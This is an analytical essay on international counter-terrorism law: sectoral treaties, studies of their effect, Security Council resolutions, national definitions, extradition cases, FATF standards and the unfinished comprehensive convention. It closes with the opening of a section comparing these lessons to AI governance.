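States still use Article 14(1). In 2023, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain relied on it to sue Iran at the ICJ over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in January 2020. Ukraine had once opted out of the article but withdrew that reservation in December 2022.

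Lack of trust also affects routine requests for legal assistance. Belarus told the UN Secretary-General that it had made such requests to several states under the bombings and financing conventions, and that they had ignored every one. Some of the requests concerned alleged attempts to seize power in Belarus between 2020 and 2024, a period when its government was imprisoning large numbers of opponents. Other governments may have had good reason to suspect that the charges were political. Even so, a state that doubts a request is supposed to refuse it on a ground that the treaty allows, rather than ignore it.

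### Did the treaties reduce attacks?

In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), the economists Sandler, Enders and Cauley tested whether international agreements, metal detectors at airports and the American bombing of Libya in 1986 had reduced terrorism. They found that the agreements had "no discernible impacts on terrorism", and that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking.

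Research of this kind relies on a database called ITERATE, which records transnational terrorist incidents since 1968 from news agencies, newspapers and monitored foreign broadcasts. An incident is transnational if it involves people or institutions from more than one country. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, describe the method of the early studies, called intervention analysis. In its simplest form, it fits an equation such as:

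y(t) = a + b × y(t−1) + c × D(t) + error

Here y(t) is the number of hijackings in one quarter of a year, and y(t−1) is the number in the previous quarter. D(t) equals 0 before a policy starts and 1 afterwards. The researcher estimates a, b and c from the data and checks whether c differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

Suppose there are 10 hijackings a quarter before airports install metal detectors, and the estimates are a = 5, b = 0.5 and c = −3. The model then predicts 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 hijackings in the first quarter with detectors, 5.5 in the next, and eventually 4. The long-run fall is therefore 6 a quarter, twice the immediate fall. To study a treaty, the researcher runs the same test with the switch set to 1 from the treaty's date. The finding of "no discernible impacts" means that tests like this one did not detect a change.

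Enders and Sandler explain the difference between metal detectors and other policies with a model of a terrorist group as a rational planner. The group has limited resources, R, to divide between attacks and legal activities such as propaganda. An attack succeeds with probability π, so the group's expected utility is:

E(U) = π × U(success) + (1 − π) × U(failure)

Metal detectors make a hijacking less likely to succeed, whereas a sectoral convention would, in this model, raise the penalty for failure through extradition requests and long sentences. That penalty matters only to a group that expects to fail, and mostly to members who expect to be caught. A treaty increases it only if the hijacker reaches a country that would otherwise have let him go.

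The group also divides its attack budget among methods so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. If hijacking becomes harder, the group moves money into kidnapping or bombing. This shift from a regulated act to an unregulated one that serves the same end is called substitution. Researchers cannot detect it with an equation for hijackings alone. Later studies therefore estimated several kinds of attack together, using a system of equations called a vector autoregression, which can show whether one kind rises as another falls. They found that when the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell, but assassinations of staff outside the grounds increased. The new pattern was arguably worse, because the attacks on buildings had usually injured nobody.

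Enders and Sandler conclude that governments should make all kinds of attack harder at once, for instance by reducing the group's resources. In the model, a group with fewer resources carries out fewer attacks of every kind. This suggests that the financing convention should do better than a convention on any one method, because money pays for all of them. The 1990 study could not test this because it was published nine years before that convention.

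Sandler and his colleagues also point out that governments have an incentive to break their agreements. When a state prosecutes a terrorist, every country benefits, but the state that holds the prisoner bears the risk of reprisals. West Germany captured three of the men who attacked the Munich Olympics in September 1972 and freed them the next month, after hijackers seized a Lufthansa plane and demanded their release.

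Later work has added little to these findings and has not overturned them. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) reviewed the research for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that assesses evidence on social policy. Out of more than 20,000 studies on terrorism, it found seven that evaluated a policy with at least moderate rigour. From these it concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may also increase other kinds of attack. Neither UN resolutions "without the implementation of metal detectors" nor harsher punishment for hijackers had been shown to work, although the research on punishment was very limited. The Hague Convention relies on such punishment, in the form of "severe penalties".

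There are several reasons not to read the null result as proof that the treaties failed:

- **Timing.** A switch that flips on one date suits a metal detector better than a treaty, which takes effect country by country. Argentina ratified the Hague Convention in 1972, Afghanistan in 1979, Algeria in 1995 and Angola in 1998. An effect that built up over decades would be hard to find this way.
- **Overlap.** The Montreal Convention came into force on 26 January 1973, the same month in which American airports began to screen all passengers. In February, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or punish hijackers, many of whom had been diverting planes to Cuba. In quarterly data, these three changes start at the same point, so some of the drop that researchers attribute to metal detectors may be due to the two agreements.
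- **Outcome.** The studies counted incidents. The conventions directly require criminal laws, custody and prosecutions, and a count of incidents does not show whether more suspects faced trial.

The objection about overlap is the most serious, because it also weakens the evidence for metal detectors. Still, a detector stops a gun at the gate even if the person carrying it is prepared to die, and a treaty may not deter such a person. The detectors probably account for most of the fall in attacks, and the treaties' effect on the number of attacks remains unknown.

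The evidence that terrorists substitute one method for another concerns metal detectors and fortified embassies. None of it shows that a treaty pushed them towards methods the treaties didn't cover. If the treaties did not make hijacking less attractive, they gave terrorists no reason to switch.

Screening became an international obligation in 1974, when ICAO adopted security standards, as an annex to its founding treaty, that require states to keep weapons off aircraft. The standards are as narrow as the Hague Convention, and neither defines terrorism, but the standards aim to prevent hijackings, while the convention deals with hijackers afterwards. The treaties' weak results are therefore not evidence against narrow rules in general.

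### Treaties written after attacks

The treaties also left gaps, partly because states usually negotiated one only after an attack had exposed the need for it.

| Attack | Treaty that followed | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Achille Lauro*, October 1985 | Rome Convention, maritime navigation | 1988 | 1992 |
| Lockerbie, December 1988 | Plastic explosives convention | 1991 | 1998 |
| Khobar Towers, June 1996 | Terrorist bombings convention | 1997 | 2001 |
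| 11 September 2001 | Beijing Convention and Protocol | 2010 | 2018 |

Four Palestinian gunmen seized the *Achille Lauro*, an Italian cruise ship, off Egypt and killed an American passenger. The old law of piracy did not cover the attack, because it requires one ship to attack another and the gunmen had boarded as passengers. The hostage-taking convention covered their threats against the people on board, but no treaty dealt with seizing a ship. Casey-Maslen recounts that the bombings convention began as an American proposal after an attack on US air force personnel at the Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia.

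The attacks of 11 September exposed several gaps in the treaties. The Hague Convention did not apply to the hijackings because the four planes were American, took off from American airports and crashed in the United States. It did not cover the planners abroad either, because it covers a hijacker's accomplices only if they are on board. The Montreal Convention was more useful because it covers destroying an aircraft and also covers accomplices, wherever they are. But no treaty made it a specific offence to use an airliner as a weapon against people on the ground. States added that offence in 2010, and it took effect nearly seventeen years after the attacks.

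Regional organisations reacted faster. *From Punishment to Pre-emption* (2022), a history of their treaties between 1990 and 2010, describes a 2002 inter-American convention that followed the 11 September attacks and a 2005 Council of Europe convention that followed the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Countries in the Americas could not easily agree on a definition of terrorism, so their convention listed offences from existing treaties instead.

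The older conventions try to deter attackers by ensuring that they face trial, which assumes that attackers intend to survive. As suicide attacks spread, that assumption became outdated, and states turned to depriving groups of money, recruits and training. The Council of Europe's 2005 convention, for example, makes it a crime to recruit or train people for terrorism, even if no attack follows.

Although some treaties lagged behind events, states concluded the nuclear terrorism convention without waiting for a nuclear attack. It still took them seven years, as Casey-Maslen notes in *International Counterterrorism Law* (2023).

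### Guns, and attacks within one country

The treaties never covered some of the most common terrorist methods. Saul's example is the attack on Mumbai in November 2008, when ten gunmen who had come from Pakistan killed 166 people at a railway station, hotels and other sites. Most of the victims were shot dead, and no sectoral convention makes it an offence to shoot people in a public place.

The bombings convention does not cover shootings, because it defines an "explosive or other lethal device" as an explosive, an incendiary weapon or a device that releases toxic or radioactive material. The definition also excludes lorries, such as the one that a man drove into a crowd in Nice in 2016, killing 86 people. The existing conventions covered parts of the Mumbai attack because the gunmen also planted bombs and took hostages. Under the financing convention, two countries may owe each other a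 duty to extradite or prosecute a donor who paid for a shooting, but not the gunman.

The gap is smaller than it sounds. Murder is a crime in every country and most extradition treaties include it, so dual criminality is no obstacle. But in these cases states don't have the duties that the conventions impose, above all the duty to extradite or prosecute. This matters most between hostile neighbours such as India and Pakistan, where extradition is least likely.

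States left out other acts on purpose. According to Casey-Maslen, four of the five UN conventions exclude purely domestic attacks. The exception is the convention on protected persons, because the attacks it covers always involve a foreign dignitary or official. The hostage-taking convention, one of the four, does not apply if the crime takes place in one country, the hostage and the suspect are both its citizens, and the suspect is still there. If the suspect flees abroad, the convention applies. The exclusion therefore does little harm to the treaties' main purpose, which is to stop suspects from finding refuge in another country, but it leaves the treaties with almost no use against a group that lives, attacks and hides in one state.

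The later treaties also largely exclude violence by states. The bombings convention exempts the official acts of a state's military forces where other international law governs them. Casey-Maslen doubts that this exemption would have protected the French secret agents who blew up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, because they do not seem to have belonged formally to the armed forces. The nuclear terrorism convention likewise excludes attacks by Russian forces on Ukrainian nuclear power plants, because the law of armed conflict governs those.

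### Hijacking by laptop

The wording of a narrow rule can also become outdated. The Hague Convention applies to a person "on board an aircraft in flight", which described every hijacker in 1970. A hacker who takes over a plane's controls from the ground does not commit the offence, even though the passengers are in the same danger.

The Beijing Protocol of 2010 amends the definition so that the hijacker need not be on board, and it adds seizure "by any technological means" to force and threats. It replaces "in flight" with "in service", which runs from the start of preparations for a flight until 24 hours after landing. It also covers people who organise a hijacking or help a hijacker escape justice, and it bars the political offence exception. If Corvia and Belmark had both joined the protocol, Corvia could not refuse on political grounds to extradite the man with the grenade.

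Few states have joined the protocol. ICAO's register, *Protocol Supplementary to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure*, lists 57 parties. Grenada has joined since, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, in its entry *Protocol supplementary to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure*. The total is less than a third of the number of parties to the Hague Convention itself. The protocol needed 22 parties to take effect and did not reach that number until 2017. China, France, Germany, India and Russia have joined. The United States and Britain signed it the day it was adopted but have not ratified it.

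As a result, there are now two legal definitions of hijacking. The new one applies between France and Germany, but only the 1970 one applies between France and the United States. If a hacker in France seized an American plane, the 1970 Hague Convention would not oblige France to extradite or prosecute him. In 2025, ICAO's assembly urged states to ratify the Beijing treaties as a way to deal with cyberattacks (ICAO, *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters*, 2026).

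The piecemeal approach let the states that drafted the protocol avoid reopening the question of what terrorism is. But an amendment to a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so each correction has to be accepted state by state. A parliament can amend its own law without this step.

### Are weapons "funds"?

Narrow terms can be as open to dispute as broad ones. In 2017, Ukraine sued Russia at the ICJ under the financing convention, arguing that Russia had failed to stop people from supplying money, weapons and training to armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The weapons included the missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in July 2014 and killed 298 people.

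Much of the case depended on the meaning of "funds". Article 1 of the convention defines it as "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible, movable or immovable", and gives examples such as bank credits, cheques and shares. A missile launcher is a tangible, movable asset, so Ukraine argued that supplying one was providing funds.

In January 2024, the ICJ disagreed. It held that "funds" means resources provided or collected for their monetary and financial value, and does not include the means of carrying out an attack, such as weapons or training camps. It relied on the examples in Article 1, on other articles about banks and financial transactions, and on the convention's purpose of suppressing financing. Supplying the missile therefore fell outside the treaty, whoever did it. Ukraine won on one point, that Russia had breached Article 9 by failing to investigate people whom Ukraine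 had identified as suspected financiers.

On the ICJ's reading, someone who wants to arm a group that plans to shoot civilians commits the financing offence if he sends it money for rifles, but not if he gives it the rifles. This reading is defensible for a treaty on financing, and a broader one would have turned the convention into a general ban on arming terrorists, which states had not negotiated. But it makes the treaty under-inclusive, because the rifles help the group at least as much as the money would.

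States that avoid defining terrorism still have to argue about definitions, but of narrower terms whose meaning a court can settle. The International Court of Justice took seven years to decide what "funds" means in the Terrorism Financing Convention. States have argued about what "terrorism" means since the 1930s, and no court has the power to impose a definition on them.

### Did the treaties produce working cooperation?

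Saul judges the treaties mostly favourably. He writes that they have "enabled the repression of much terrorism" without defining it and have produced "functional transnational cooperation", although making treaties ad hoc, in reaction to events, has left gaps.

The claim about cooperation is well supported if it means that a legal system for cooperation exists. Nearly all states have accepted the same descriptions of a dozen crimes and the same rules on who may try them, and prosecutors and governments have relied on both. Cooperation is much less reliable when states distrust each other, as in the cases of Libya and Belarus. The evidence does not support the claim that the treaties repressed much terrorism. They have helped to convict some terrorists, but the available studies have not detected any effect on the number of attacks.

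It is also unclear how many of the gaps a general definition would have closed. The Draft Comprehensive Convention would apply to attacks meant to intimidate a population or compel a government, whatever the weapon. It would therefore cover the gunmen in Mumbai and the driver in Nice, and it would not need updating for each new method. But according to Casey-Maslen, the draft leaves out purely domestic attacks and much of what armed forces do. A definition would not have made Britain trust a Libyan court either. States could also have closed the gap that Mumbai exposed with one more sectoral convention, on armed attacks in public places, but they have not written one.

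## What did the missing definition cost after 2001?

Until 2001, the lack of a general definition of "terrorism" did little legal harm, because almost nothing in international law depended on the word. That changed seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, when the UN Security Council ordered every country to make terrorism a crime.

### An order without a definition

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members. Paragraph 2(e) requires states to make "terrorist acts" serious offences in their own law and to bring to justice anyone who helps finance, plan, prepare or support them. Other paragraphs require states to freeze the assets of people who commit such acts and to deny them refuge. The Council also called on states not to accept "claims of political motivation" as a reason to refuse to extradite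 alleged terrorists. States had 90 days to report to a new committee on what they had done.

The resolution does not define a terrorist act, although its drafters had a model. Paragraph 1(b), on funding, closely follows the 1999 financing convention. The convention specifies the acts that the money must be for, but the Council wrote only "terrorist acts".

In an article for the Global Observatory, an online magazine on UN affairs, Saul calls this omission "tactically brilliant". Governments wanted measures quickly, and the Council's fifteen members would probably not have agreed on a definition. If they had, other states might have refused to apply it. Britain's ambassador at the time, Jeremy Greenstock, summed up the Council's attitude: "What looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism."

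States negotiate the words of a treaty and can decline to join it, but here the Council had legislated for all states, and it did so again. *Revisiting Security Council action on terrorism* (McKeever, 2021) describes the Council's output as modest for a decade and much larger after the rise of the Islamic State group in 2014, and lists sixteen resolutions between then and 2019. McKeever, a UN legal officer writing in a personal capacity, thinks such law-making should be exceptional. The Council's later orders, such as the duty to stop the travel of "foreign terrorist fighters", also depend on the undefined word "terrorism".

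### What governments wrote

Most states began to pass terrorism offences only after this order, and their definitions vary widely. Saul finds that Iraq's definition covers civil war and sectarian strife, Egypt's covers public disorder and Peru's covers subversion of the constitution. Uzbekistan's covers harming international relations, and Saudi Arabia's covers violating honour. Some common law countries have narrower definitions, which require a political, religious or ideological cause. Some also exempt protests and strikes that are not meant to kill, cause serious injury or endanger public health and safety.

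Countries also disagree about whether fighting in a war can be terrorism. Under British and Australian law, a rebel who attacks only an enemy barracks and obeys the laws of war can still be a terrorist. Some EU states exempt such fighting. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court accepted that several terrorism treaties exclude parts of armed conflict, but found that international law does not stop a country from applying its own terrorism offences to those parts. Saul objects that this approach removes a reason for armed groups to spare civilians, because the law treats them as terrorists whether they do or not.

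Broad definitions conflict with the principle of legality, which requires that people can tell in advance which acts are crimes. The Council made this problem worse by also requiring states to criminalise preparing and supporting terrorism. If a country's definition of terrorism includes disturbing public order, printing leaflets for a banned march could count as preparing terrorism, and lending someone the printer could count as supporting it.

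Saul calls the Council "negligent" for leaving governments so free, given how often they had abused terrorism laws before. *After a Failed U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Review* (Just Security, 2026), an analysis by human rights advocates, likewise argues that the lack of a definition leaves room to repress activists, journalists and minorities. During UN negotiations in 2026, several states proposed equating hate speech with terrorism.

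But the missing definition is only part of the explanation. Three regional treaties from 1998 and 1999, by the Arab League, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) and the African Union, already defined terrorism. Saul criticises treaties of this kind for covering threats to a state's "stability" or "political unity", or to a person's "honour". Governments that wanted a broad definition had one before the Security Council acted, and a UN definition written in 2001 might have resembled theirs. The Council's omission did more specific damage by letting a government present a repressive law as compliance with a binding UN order, and by leaving the committee that reviewed national laws without a definition to check them against.

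### A Turkish sentence in a Swedish court

Different definitions also make it harder to extradite suspects, because extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality). In July 2023, the Swedish Supreme Court (2023) decided a case in which the Turkish and Swedish definitions did not overlap.

Turkey blames a failed coup in July 2016 on the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric who lived in the United States, and classes his movement as an armed terrorist organisation. The movement denies any part in the coup. In February 2018, a court in the Turkish city of Osmaniye sentenced a man, whom the Swedish judges call OE, to six years and three months in prison for belonging to the movement. According to the Turkish judgment, he had downloaded and used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the movement used. OE went to Sweden, which recognised him as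 a refugee in April 2021, and Turkey asked Sweden to extradite him to serve his sentence.

Swedish law allows extradition only for conduct that is also a crime in Sweden, punishable by at least a year in prison. The judges ask whether the conduct would have been an offence if the suspect had done the same thing in Sweden or against Swedish interests. The crime can have a different name in each country, and the two countries' laws need not match in general.

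The nearest Swedish offence had been in force for six weeks. Since 1 June 2023, it has been a crime to participate in a terrorist organisation in a way that is apt to promote, strengthen or support it. A terrorist organisation is a group of people who commit terrorist offences, or attempt, prepare or conspire to commit them. Participation requires some activity that forms a natural part of the group's work.

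The judges held that downloading and using an app is not participation in this sense. They also found that, on a strict test, the request did not meet the Swedish definitions of a terrorist organisation and a terrorist offence. They considered a strict test justified in some cases because dual criminality exists to ensure that Sweden finds it acceptable to treat the conduct as a crime. Turkey's request therefore failed. It would have failed anyway, because Swedish law also forbids extraditing someone who risks persecution, and the reasons for OE's refugee status still applied.

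Both countries could say they were obeying Resolution 1373, because each had made terrorism a serious crime and was ready to punish the people it regarded as terrorists. If Turkey had wanted OE for hijacking a plane, Sweden would have had a matching offence and a duty under the Hague Convention to extradite or prosecute him. No sectoral convention covers membership of an organisation, so Sweden had no such duty and its prosecutors had no crime to charge him with.

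The refusal also mattered diplomatically. DW's *Sweden's top court bars Turkey's extradition requests* (2023) reported that Turkey had made extraditions a key demand before it would let Sweden join NATO, and that the court blocked a second man's extradition on the same day. In November 2025, after Sweden had joined, its government rejected two more requests. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Sweden rejects Turkey's extradition request for journalist Abdullah Bozkurt* reported that one concerned a journalist whom Turkey accused of leading a terrorist organisation.

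The refusal in OE's case is hard to call a harm, because in cases like this dual criminality protects people from another country's overly broad law. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in September 2023 that Turkish courts had treated use of ByLock as almost automatic proof of membership, without establishing intent, and that this breached the rule against punishment without law. In June 2026, Turkey's Constitutional Court nevertheless upheld another conviction based mainly on the app, according to *Turkey's top court rejects rights violation claim in ByLock conviction*. The article, from the Stockholm Center for Freedom, which is run by Turkish exiles, also cites Turkish justice ministry figures of more than 127,000 convictions for links to the movement since 2016.

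An agreed definition of a terrorist act might not have changed the outcome, because Sweden and Turkey disagreed about whether the movement was a terrorist organisation and whether using an app proved that someone belonged to it.

Saul worries that a real terrorist may escape because his conduct is an offence in one country but not in the other, though he gives no example. This should be rare for shootings and bombings, since murder is a crime everywhere. People who recruit, train or supply attackers are more likely to escape, because their conduct may not be a crime unless a terrorism law makes it one.

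### A definition assembled from the treaties

After criticism from human rights bodies, the Council gave some guidance in October 2004. In *Resolution 1566* (2004), it declared that certain criminal acts are never justifiable, whatever the political or religious reasons for them. An act belongs to this group only if it meets three conditions together:

1. The attacker intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages.
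2. The purpose is to provoke a state of terror, to intimidate a population, or to compel a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it.
3. The act is an offence under the existing conventions and protocols on terrorism.

The table applies the conditions to four invented attacks, each by a group that has come from abroad.

| Attack | Intent to kill or injure, or hostages | Purpose | Treaty offence | All three? |
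|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing a crowded station to force a government to free prisoners | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kidnapping a banker for a ransom from his family | yes | no | yes | no |
| Blowing up an empty power station to force a government to free prisoners | no | yes | yes | no |
| Shooting shoppers to force a government to free prisoners | yes | yes | no | no |

The kidnapping shows the advantage of this approach. The hostage-taking convention covers ordinary gangsters, but the condition about purpose excludes them. The conditions also rest on offences that states negotiated carefully and accepted widely, so people can find out what is prohibited. The UN's special rapporteur on human rights and terrorism was satisfied with the result.

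The definition leaves out both the power station and the shoppers. Saul points out that its conditions cover only harm to people, and so exclude attacks on infrastructure, communications or the environment. They also exclude shootings and many purely domestic attacks, because the definition was assembled from narrow treaties that exclude them. Yet Resolution 1373 requires states to act against domestic terrorism too.

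Saul finds that the guidance has not noticeably influenced national definitions. It does not oblige states to change their laws, and it came three years after the order to pass them. He also sees little sign that the Council or its staff have pressed states to follow it. In their own guidance from 2020, the staff encourage states to enact the treaty offences and say only that any other definition should comply with human rights law.

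### The Lebanon tribunal

In 2011, judges claimed that a definition already existed. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon was a UN-backed court for prosecuting bombings in Lebanon in 2005. Its appeals chamber had to interpret the crime of terrorism in Lebanese law, and it turned for help to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The judges concluded that custom recognises a crime of terrorism in peacetime, with three elements:

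- a criminal act, such as murder, kidnapping or arson, or the threat of one
- an intent to spread fear among the population, or to coerce a national or international authority
- a transnational element

Unlike Resolution 1566, this definition does not require the act to be a treaty offence, so it would cover a shooting. It also does not require a political or religious motive. The judges acknowledged that requiring a motive would narrow the crime and make it more certain, but thought that custom did not yet demand one.

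The judges' main evidence was a set of 37 national laws that they called "concordant", but Saul objects that these laws do not agree. He regards the definitions from Iraq, Egypt, Peru, Uzbekistan and Saudi Arabia, all among the 37, as fundamentally different ideas of terrorism. The judges also mixed laws on domestic terrorism with laws on international terrorism, and criminal definitions with definitions written for other purposes. They did not mention the laws of about 160 other states, which Saul believes differ even more. They cited Resolution 1566 in support, although its wording depends on the treaty offences and their definition does not.

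Saul's objection is convincing. In 1998, states left terrorism out of the statute of the International Criminal Court, and the conference recorded its regret that they could agree on "no generally acceptable definition". The judges would have needed strong evidence that custom had formed in the thirteen years since. Saul adds that authoritative national courts have not accepted that an agreed definition exists.

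He concedes part of their point, writing that there is now a "basic legal consensus" that terrorism is criminal violence meant to intimidate a population or coerce a government. Nearly every national law would cover a bomb in a market. But the definition of a crime also needs an outer limit, so that a judge can acquit someone whose conduct falls outside it, and the 37 laws have little in common on where that limit is.

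### A definition that banks enforce

*The Lexicon of Terror* (2022), by Juan Zarate and Sarah Watson, argues that states have quietly adopted a definition of terrorism through the rules on financial crime. Zarate was the US Treasury's assistant secretary for terrorist financing, and Watson is a bank examiner. Their evidence concerns the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to those standards, including the members of FATF's nine regional partner bodies.

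The FATF copies its definition of a terrorist act from the financing convention, including both the list of treaties and the general clause. Each member must make it a crime to finance such acts, and also to finance a terrorist or a terrorist organisation even without a link to a particular attack. Assessors from other member countries then rate its laws. The FATF may put a country with poor ratings on a public "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. It may put a country that will not cooperate on a "black list", and all members must then take measures against that country.

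These lists matter because banks treat them as a warning. Zarate and Watson cite a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper on 89 emerging and developing countries, which found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a grey-listing. Other studies, mostly with older data, found little or no effect. Governments still behave as though the effect is real. Pakistan's foreign minister told reporters that staying on the grey list could cost the country $10 billion a year.

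By February 2022, the FATF had published ratings for 120 countries and territories under its current method. At first, 31 of them had an inadequate offence of terrorist financing. Eleven then corrected it, which left 100 that met the standard fully or largely. Some had long demanded an exemption for liberation struggles:

- **Malaysia** had submitted the OIC's proposal for such an exemption at the UN. In 2015 it received a perfect score for a financing law without one.
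- **Pakistan** had claimed such an exemption when it joined the bombings convention. By 2019 its financing law contained no exception that the FATF considered impermissible.
- **Iran** kept an exemption for groups fighting "foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". In February 2020 the FATF reimposed full countermeasures. Any member could have blocked this, since the FATF decides by consensus, but none did.

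This is better evidence of agreement than the Lebanon tribunal had, because assessors compared each law with a single text. It also weakens the view that the dispute over freedom fighters makes any definition impossible, but it does not amount to a general definition of terrorism.

The FATF tests whether a country's law covers enough, so a law that covers far too much can still pass. Zarate and Watson name five countries that remained below the standard after follow-up reviews, and every fault they describe is an omission. Slovenia, for example, had not made it a crime to finance a terrorist organisation for any purpose. None of their examples involves a country being rated lower because its definition includes peaceful dissent. They accept that repressive governments could misuse the FATF's approach, but reply that any definition can be abused.

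The standard also applies only to financing. Zarate and Watson are right that a country cannot define the financing of terrorism without defining terrorism, but it can use that definition for donors and a broader one for everybody else. Belonging to the FATF did not help Sweden and Turkey agree about OE. As Zarate and Watson acknowledge, the FATF's texts leave unclear when contributing to a group makes someone a terrorist. The texts also don't settle how much of a large organisation counts. The United States listed all of Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and militia, as a terrorist group in 1997, while the EU listed only its military wing in 2013.

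Finally, governments adopted the wording under threat of financial penalties. Such threats can make a definition effective, but a government that adopts a definition under threat may not accept it for other purposes. Zarate and Watson do not claim that the FATF's standards are international law, and they leave open how the definition applies in armed conflict, the question that has stalled the general treaty.

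### The treaty that states have not finished

In December 1996, the General Assembly set up a committee to write conventions on terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism and then to develop a comprehensive legal framework. States have adopted both conventions. The Draft Comprehensive Convention remains unfinished, although Saul reports that states had agreed on most of its 27 articles by 2002, including the definition.

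Under draft Article 2, it is an offence to unlawfully and intentionally cause any of the following, if the purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation:

- death or serious injury to any person
- serious damage to public or private property, or to the environment
- other damage to such property that causes, or is likely to cause, major economic loss

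The draft treaty takes its test of purpose from the financing convention but covers much more than that convention's general clause, which deals only with killing and serious injury. It has no exception for protest, so campaigners who wreck a pipeline to make a government change its energy policy would fit the wording, even if they took care to hurt nobody. Like most national laws, it also has no exception for just causes, so assassinating Hitler would be terrorism, as Saul observes. Finishing the treaty would therefore not have removed the problem of over-broad definitions.

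States disagree about whom to exempt. Like the bombings convention, the draft excludes the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict, which the laws of war govern. It also excludes what a state's military does on official duty, insofar as other international law governs it. The OIC, a group of more than fifty mostly Muslim countries, has proposed exempting the "parties" to a conflict instead of their armed forces, and would expressly extend this exemption to situations of foreign occupation. It would exempt a state's military in peacetime only when soldiers act "in conformity" with international law.

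Suppose that Arland, the invented country whose separatists produced the hijacker, is at war with them.

- **A separatist fighter shoots soldiers in battle.** The draft exempts him if "armed forces" includes organised rebels. Saul thinks it does, because the Geneva Conventions use the phrase that way, but some states have read it as meaning government forces only. The OIC's wording would exempt him more clearly.
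- **A farmer joins the fighting for one afternoon.** He does not belong to anyone's armed forces, so the draft would cover him if he meant to put pressure on Arland's government. The OIC's wording might exempt him as part of a "party".
- **After the war, Arland's soldiers fire on a crowd to frighten the region.** The draft exempts them, because human rights law already governs what they did. The OIC's wording would make them terrorists, because they broke that law.

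An exemption from the treaty would not make an attack lawful. Deliberately attacking civilians in wartime is a war crime, and in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo was a war crime of spreading terror. Saul suggests that states could settle the doubt about rebels by defining "armed forces" in the treaty, which would take only one more sentence. They have not done so, which supports his view that the obstacle is political.

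The draft has made little progress since 2013, when negotiators published a revised text with eight competing proposals. Seven concerned self-determination or violence by states. Two, from Nicaragua and Cuba, would make it an offence for people who control a state's armed forces to order or permit such attacks. A working group has since met briefly in some years. In 2024 it held two meetings, where the chair tried out his own proposed definition, according to a United Nations report. It met twice again in 2025, and according to a United Nations summary of that autumn's debate, a number of delegations thought formal negotiations might be premature. The United Nations reports that the General Assembly then recommended another working group for 2026.

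Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reported that on 1 July 2026 the General Assembly voted 140 to 3 for a text that urges states to "make every effort" to conclude the convention. The text was a review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy, which states had always adopted by consensus since 2006. The United States called the vote because it considered the strategy "bloated, outdated and lacking focus", and only Israel and Argentina joined it in voting no. The result is weak evidence of states' views on the convention, since the Assembly had reused the previous review's text almost unchanged.

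India raised the anti-terror convention again in the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, on 6 October 2026. Its delegate asked for early adoption and for action against everyone behind the massacre of 26 civilians at Pahalgam in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026). India blames the delay on countries that distinguish "good" terrorists from "bad" ones. This explanation describes one side of the dispute fairly enough, but leaves out the demand that the treaty also cover violence by states.

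The narrow treaties supplied much of the draft, including its test of purpose, its exclusions and its bar on the political offence exception. They may also have reduced the pressure to finish it, because a government that wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September already had a finished treaty to sign. Nearly two-thirds of the states that signed the financing convention did so between the attacks and the end of 2001, when the Security Council was urging them to join through Resolution 1373. In the 2024 working group, some delegations said that states should concentrate on joining the existing instruments, and one view was that the group's work must not duplicate or damage existing policy frameworks.

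The pressure in 2001 and 2002 was strong enough to settle most of the draft general treaty on terrorism, but negotiations still stalled over liberation struggles and violence by states, the questions that had divided the General Assembly in 1972. States had only a few sectoral conventions in 1972, so those treaties cannot have caused the deadlock. The bombings convention, which most states have joined, contains almost the same exclusions that states refuse to accept in the general treaty. There they only limit which bombings the convention covers, but in a general treaty they would determine who is a terrorist.

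## Which lessons from terrorism carry over to AI?

The terrorism treaties suggest that states can agree on narrow rules even when they disagree about terrorism as a whole. Resolution 1373 suggests that problems arise when a law depends on a term with no agreed definition. Whether these lessons apply to AI depends on how similar the two subjects are. Writers on AI governance have hardly discussed this, so the comparison is an inference from two separate literatures.

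### Which analogies do AI writers use?

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Kgomosotho (2025), *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, a policy note on military AI. Kgomosotho writes that counter-terrorism policies after 11 September 2001 introduced phrases such as the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which some governments use to justify attacking armed groups on another country's territory. States are still deeply divided over these phrases. Kgomosotho sees a similar risk in "bias mitigation", a phrase common in military AI policies, because human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, not just reduce it. However, the note compares vocabulary rather than treaties. Other work that covers both subjects, such as Martini (2024), *AI, counter-terrorism and global governance*, is about AI in counter-terrorism.

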